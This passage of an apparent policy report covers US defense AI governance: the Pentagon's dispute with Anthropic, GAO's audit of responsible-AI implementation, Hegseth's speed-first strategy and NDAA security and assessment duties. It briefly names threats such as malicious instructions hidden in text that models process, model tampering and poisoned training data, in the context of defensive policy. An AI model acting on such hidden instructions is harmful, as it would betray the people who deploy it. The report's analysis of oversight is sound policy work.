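| "Any lawful use" | Keep vendors from limiting military uses | No restrictions beyond the law | Due by 8 July 2026 |
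| October 2026 templates | Enforce truthfulness and ideological neutrality | Documents that show compliance | Issued on 20 October 2026 |

The October templates could still help with ordinary risk management, since documents about how a developer shaped a model's answers may also show where the model is unreliable. But the templates do not cover everything DoD buys. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) lists models on national security systems among the exceptions to the White House policy. The intelligence summarizer could well fall under that exception, while a chatbot that drafts routine office emails would not.

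### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" policy led to a public break with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term, which Anthropic refused.

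Trump and Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By July, DoD was requiring contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 29 September, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

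The best argument for DoD's side is that depending on a vendor for mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if the vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. A commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will be available. Declining to renew Anthropic's contract might not have solved this problem, because other contractors could have kept building Claude into the systems they supply.

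Anthropic's best argument is that supply chain powers exist to counter threats such as spying and sabotage, whereas it had only refused a customer's terms. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warns of "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. If refusing a term is enough to justify exclusion, any vendor that negotiates over how the military may use its product seriously risks being excluded.

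The courts have split, partly because DoD made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in a brief. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on one of them and called the government's record "slim". DoD can still stop using Claude and choose another supplier under the ruling, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarizes the majority's view that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s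 Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

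## How far the plans were carried out, and the dispute over speed

From September 2024 to October 2026, GAO audited how far DoD had carried out its plans for responsible AI. A Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defense bill had called for the review.

The auditors surveyed ten components and asked each about one AI use case. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and three agencies that handle military intelligence, mapping, and defense against weapons of mass destruction. The use cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

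The ten cases are a small sample of the 378 that DoD had reported by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the real total was probably higher. GAO cautioned that the results cannot show how common a problem is across the department. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and GAO's summaries of the cases were current through March 2026. Respondents therefore answered about five months before Hegseth issued his AI strategy, so the strategy probably did not cause most of the gaps they described.

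### What the ten components reported

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Governance tenet | All ten had taken at least one step to apply it |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Monitoring after fielding | Seven expected it to be continuous, and three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, and four had not |
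| Requirements | Four said that none matched the responsible AI tenets |

The components did best on governance, where they can make progress by creating committees. They did worse on work under the lifecycle tenet, which requires someone to study a particular system and write down what could go wrong with it.

The four cases without identified risks are hard to interpret. An early research project might have none to report yet, since the Pathway calls for less work on immature and low-risk projects. But the team behind a target recognition system close to fielding should have identified some. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a system can pass every test and still get worse in use.

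Some components also described obstacles. Bot Mutiny reports that a Marine Corps respondent said responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. CDAO put its Toolkit on a public website, where teams cannot enter classified details about a weapon or its data, so teams doing some of the most sensitive work may have the least help.

An Air Force respondent complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. In 2022 the Pathway had called for contract clauses on testing and documentation that were meant to prevent this.

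### Twenty-nine unfinished tasks

CDAO's records showed that 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after Hicks signed it. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with DoD's own targets of 56% complete by fiscal year 2024, 76% by 2025 and 84% by 2026.

By April 2026, DoD had finished 35 lines, or 54.7%. That was one short of the 36 it needed to reach its first target, which was for the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. To reach the 2026 target, it would have had to finish another 19 lines by the end of September 2026.

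No public source appears to name the 29 unfinished lines, so it is unclear how many of the nine lifecycle lines are among them. CDAO released the Responsible AI Toolkit in 2023, which suggests that line 3.2.1 is complete. The Acquisition Toolkit under line 3.1.1 is more likely to be unfinished, because CDAO still described it as a plan in September 2025. The status of the other seven lines is unclear.

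A count of finished lines is a poor measure because it gives naming an official the same weight as writing contract language for the whole department. Even if DoD had finished all 64 lines, it could not tell from the count whether its AI systems were failing less often. Bureaucracy Times also reports that GAO found CDAO had no metrics for the implementation of responsible AI.

### Three people and a council that stopped meeting

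Progress was slow partly because very few people were doing the central work. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions for CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist and specialists in systems engineering and program management. The division had filled three by February 2026. GAO did not identify the vacant posts, so it is unclear which skills the division lacked.

CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office restructured following its August 2025 move to the under secretary for research and engineering. Two other CDAO branches share some of the work. According to GAO, a policy branch examines AI use cases for gaps in existing rules, and a development branch plans to collect lessons from the use of responsible AI tools. These branches could make up for some of the missing staff, but GAO still recommended that CDAO address the division's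 needs.

The components were supposed to help one another through the Responsible AI Working Council, a forum for their representatives that Hicks had created in 2021. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including the generative AI toolkit, which gives guidance to project teams, and a government-wide project on AI risk management.

Officials from four components said that during the gap they ran into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its tasks under the Pathway. The Air Force was building its own oversight structure and struggled to find out what other components were doing. The council has met again since, but it still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that the council could lapse again.

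GAO recommended that CDAO issue a charter for the council and address the division's workforce needs. DoD agreed to both recommendations by email. EconoTimes reported in late October that both remained open, with no completion date.

A charter is short enough that DoD could write one in a week, but hiring is harder, and DoD's record on earlier advice is not encouraging. Older GAO recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce were still open in May 2026, and GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry them out. These probably include recommendations from an earlier audit that DoD assign responsibility and set a timeline for defining its AI workforce.

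### The argument that care speeds adoption

The Pathway's supporters do not accept that DoD must choose between careful AI and fast AI. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People use AI that they trust and hesitate to use AI that they don't.
2. Documented risk work, such as assessments, tests and monitoring, earns their trust.
3. Teams can scale this work to the risk, so it costs little where little can go wrong.
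4. Responsible AI therefore speeds up adoption.

CDAO organized its staff around this idea. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and also to reduce policy barriers.

The first premise is plausible, particularly where a mistake could kill an operator. But people also use tools because they are convenient or because a commander tells them to. The second premise is true only of systems that turn out to work. An honest assessment of a bad detector should make crews trust it less, which is a good result but does not speed up its adoption. The third premise depends on teams judging their own risks correctly and having someone available who knows how to do it.

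Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that trust save more time than the risk work takes. If a three-month assessment saves one month of hesitation, it slows adoption by two months. It may still be worth doing for safety reasons.

### "Speed wins"

Hegseth took a different view in the Department of War's January 2026 strategy. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. In a large bureaucracy, the word can mean getting every office to agree, but the statement is much more alarming if he meant it as AI researchers do, for whether a system pursues the goals its developers intend.

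Under the strategy, CDAO is to measure how quickly its leading AI projects deploy and update their systems, and to rank a larger group of projects by speed and impact. Hegseth also wants small teams to give operators AI, collect their feedback within days and release improvements. Which AI projects get funded will depend mainly on measures of their usage and effect on the mission.

The Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements and refer other obstacles to the deputy secretary. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes data sharing, security approvals, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said DoD now treated barriers in these areas as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

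The board could presumably waive much of the Pathway, which rests largely on department policy. The Toolkit is voluntary and needs no waiver. The under secretary who oversees the board now also supervises CDAO, so one official can quickly settle a conflict between speed and care.

There is a reasonable case for the 30-day target for deploying new commercial models. Models improve quickly, and staff using last year's model may encounter errors that its developer has already fixed. An automated set of test questions can run within days. But a trial in which aircrews use a new model on realistic missions would be difficult to arrange in 30 days, especially because the period begins when the vendor releases the model to the public. DoD could gain time by asking vendors for early access.

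### Where the two sides disagree

Hegseth mainly disagrees about what holds adoption back. He thinks it is procedure more than distrust, though he does not deny that people prefer AI they trust. He also offers an alternative to the second premise, which is that operators who use a system and see its faults fixed within days could come to trust it without reading any assessments. By listing testing and certification among the blockers, he casts doubt on the claim that they are a small burden.

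*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a 2026 law article, criticizes Hegseth's strategy for presenting governance and speed as a zero-sum trade-off and for turning governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception".

Some evidence for Hegseth's side comes from GenAI.mil, the platform that gives DoD staff access to commercial models. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave an example of how the department had adopted AI through the platform, saying it had cut the staff time needed to prepare reports for Congress, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* (2026). Staff did this without waiting for DoD to finish the Pathway, so distrust was apparently not much of an obstacle to this kind of use.

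However, an employee who drafts a report with a chatbot can read it before sending it, while a pilot deciding whether to rely on a submarine detector has less chance to check its output and more to lose if it is wrong. A report written faster may also be worse. The use of GenAI.mil gives some reason to doubt the first premise for office tools, but very little for combat systems.

GAO's survey did not show that risk work increased trust or saved time, and CDAO had no measure of either effect. But if four of the ten use cases had no requirements matching the tenets, responsible AI is very unlikely to have slowed those four down. Hegseth may be right that security approvals and contracting take too long, but DoD could speed those up without dropping risk assessment.

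A hypothetical example shows when speed is worthwhile. Crews encounter 100 submarines every three months and find 60 of them by eye. With a new detector they would probably find 80, but there is a 25% chance that it would work badly in local waters and they would find only 30. A three-month test would show whether the detector works well there.

- **Field it now, without monitoring:** crews find an average of 67.5 submarines per quarter (75% of 80 plus 25% of 30).
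- **Test first:** crews find 60 in the first quarter. The Navy then fields the detector only if it works, and the average rises to 75.
- **Field it now and monitor it:** crews find an average of 67.5 in the first quarter. The Navy then withdraws the detector if it is working badly, and the average rises to 75.

Fielding the detector immediately is ahead of testing it for three months first until the six-month mark, when the two plans are level at 135 submarines each. After that, testing first is ahead. The third plan beats both. Hegseth's case is therefore strong here if someone is checking how the detector performs, but weak otherwise. Three of GAO's ten respondents did not know whether anyone would be checking.

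The example counts only missed submarines. If the detector's mistakes could lead a crew to attack a civilian vessel, monitoring would reveal the problem only after people had died, and testing first would be worth a longer delay.

### What the board cannot waive

Congress passed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 in December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth issued the strategy. The act's requirements are statutory, so the board has no power over them.

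Congress ordered DoD to create a team, led by CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The text is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI laws. The framework must cover performance standards, documentation, testing procedures, security, and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, which makes the Pathway's idea of proportionality part of the law. DoD must then assess every "major" AI system by January 2028.

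The definition of "major" can exclude dangerous systems that have few users. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 DoD users a year, supports military operations or other department functions, and is connected to an information system whose failure or compromise would be serious. GenAI.mil could easily qualify, but a submarine detector with 300 operators would not, no matter how dangerous its errors were. The team's general guidelines could still apply to the detector.

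According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), DoD must have a department-wide security policy against threats such as model tampering, model theft, and malicious instructions hidden in the text that models process. The policy must cover the whole life of a system, including auditing and monitoring.

Section 1513 extends the effort to suppliers. LawAI, a legal research group, lists physical and cybersecurity requirements for buying AI systems among the act's notable provisions. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the act's rules on hardware and supply chain security, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that purchasing requirements will give vendors a commercial reason to protect against model theft and poisoned training data. These security requirements are narrower than the Pathway's contract clauses, since a vendor could still sell DoD a detector that is fully protected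 against intruders but fails in cold water.

President Trump set further requirements on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered national security agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and to test, evaluate, validate and verify it rigorously. He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which is close to DoD's principle that AI should be governable.

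Trump also told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could complicate the 30-day target. If a vendor updates its model every month, someone in the government has to approve each material change and will need a basis for the decision.

Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum favors speed or caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads it and an executive order from the same week as signs of a more cautious stance. The text supports both readings. Trump told agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers and adopt the most advanced models rapidly, but he also required testing. The memorandum is not a statute,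 although a DoD board could hardly waive a presidential order.

The main deadlines are as follows:

| Duty | Source | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Create the AI assessment team | Section 1533 | 1 June 2026 |
| Adopt an AI security policy | Section 1512 | 16 June 2026 |
| Report to Congress on AI security | Section 1512 | 31 August 2026 |
| Update the directive on autonomous weapons | June memorandum | 3 September 2026 |
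| Issue a policy on AI in national security systems | June memorandum | 3 September 2026 |
| Submit standard testing methods for review | June memorandum | 3 October 2026 |
| Finish the assessment framework | Section 1533 | 1 June 2027 |
| Assess all major AI systems | Section 1533 | 1 January 2028 |

The first six dates have passed, and it is unclear whether DoD and the other agencies met them. Outsiders may not find out soon, because DoD briefs congressional committees on its progress under section 1533, and White House officials review the testing methods before any publication.

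The new directive on autonomous weapons matters most for the Toolkit, because teams will have much less reason to complete an assessment if the directive drops the existing requirement that projects show how they plan to be consistent with the Pathway.

### Is the Pathway still in force?

DoD does not appear to have withdrawn or replaced the Pathway. CDAO was still tracking its lines of effort in April 2026, and GAO treated it as current guidance in October. But in January Hegseth had ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy, and CDAO's policy branch plans to write new policies or adjust old ones. CDAO can therefore keep the Pathway while changing much of what teams are expected to do under it.

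Congress may change the rules again. The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of the next defense act lists a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, as well as a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.
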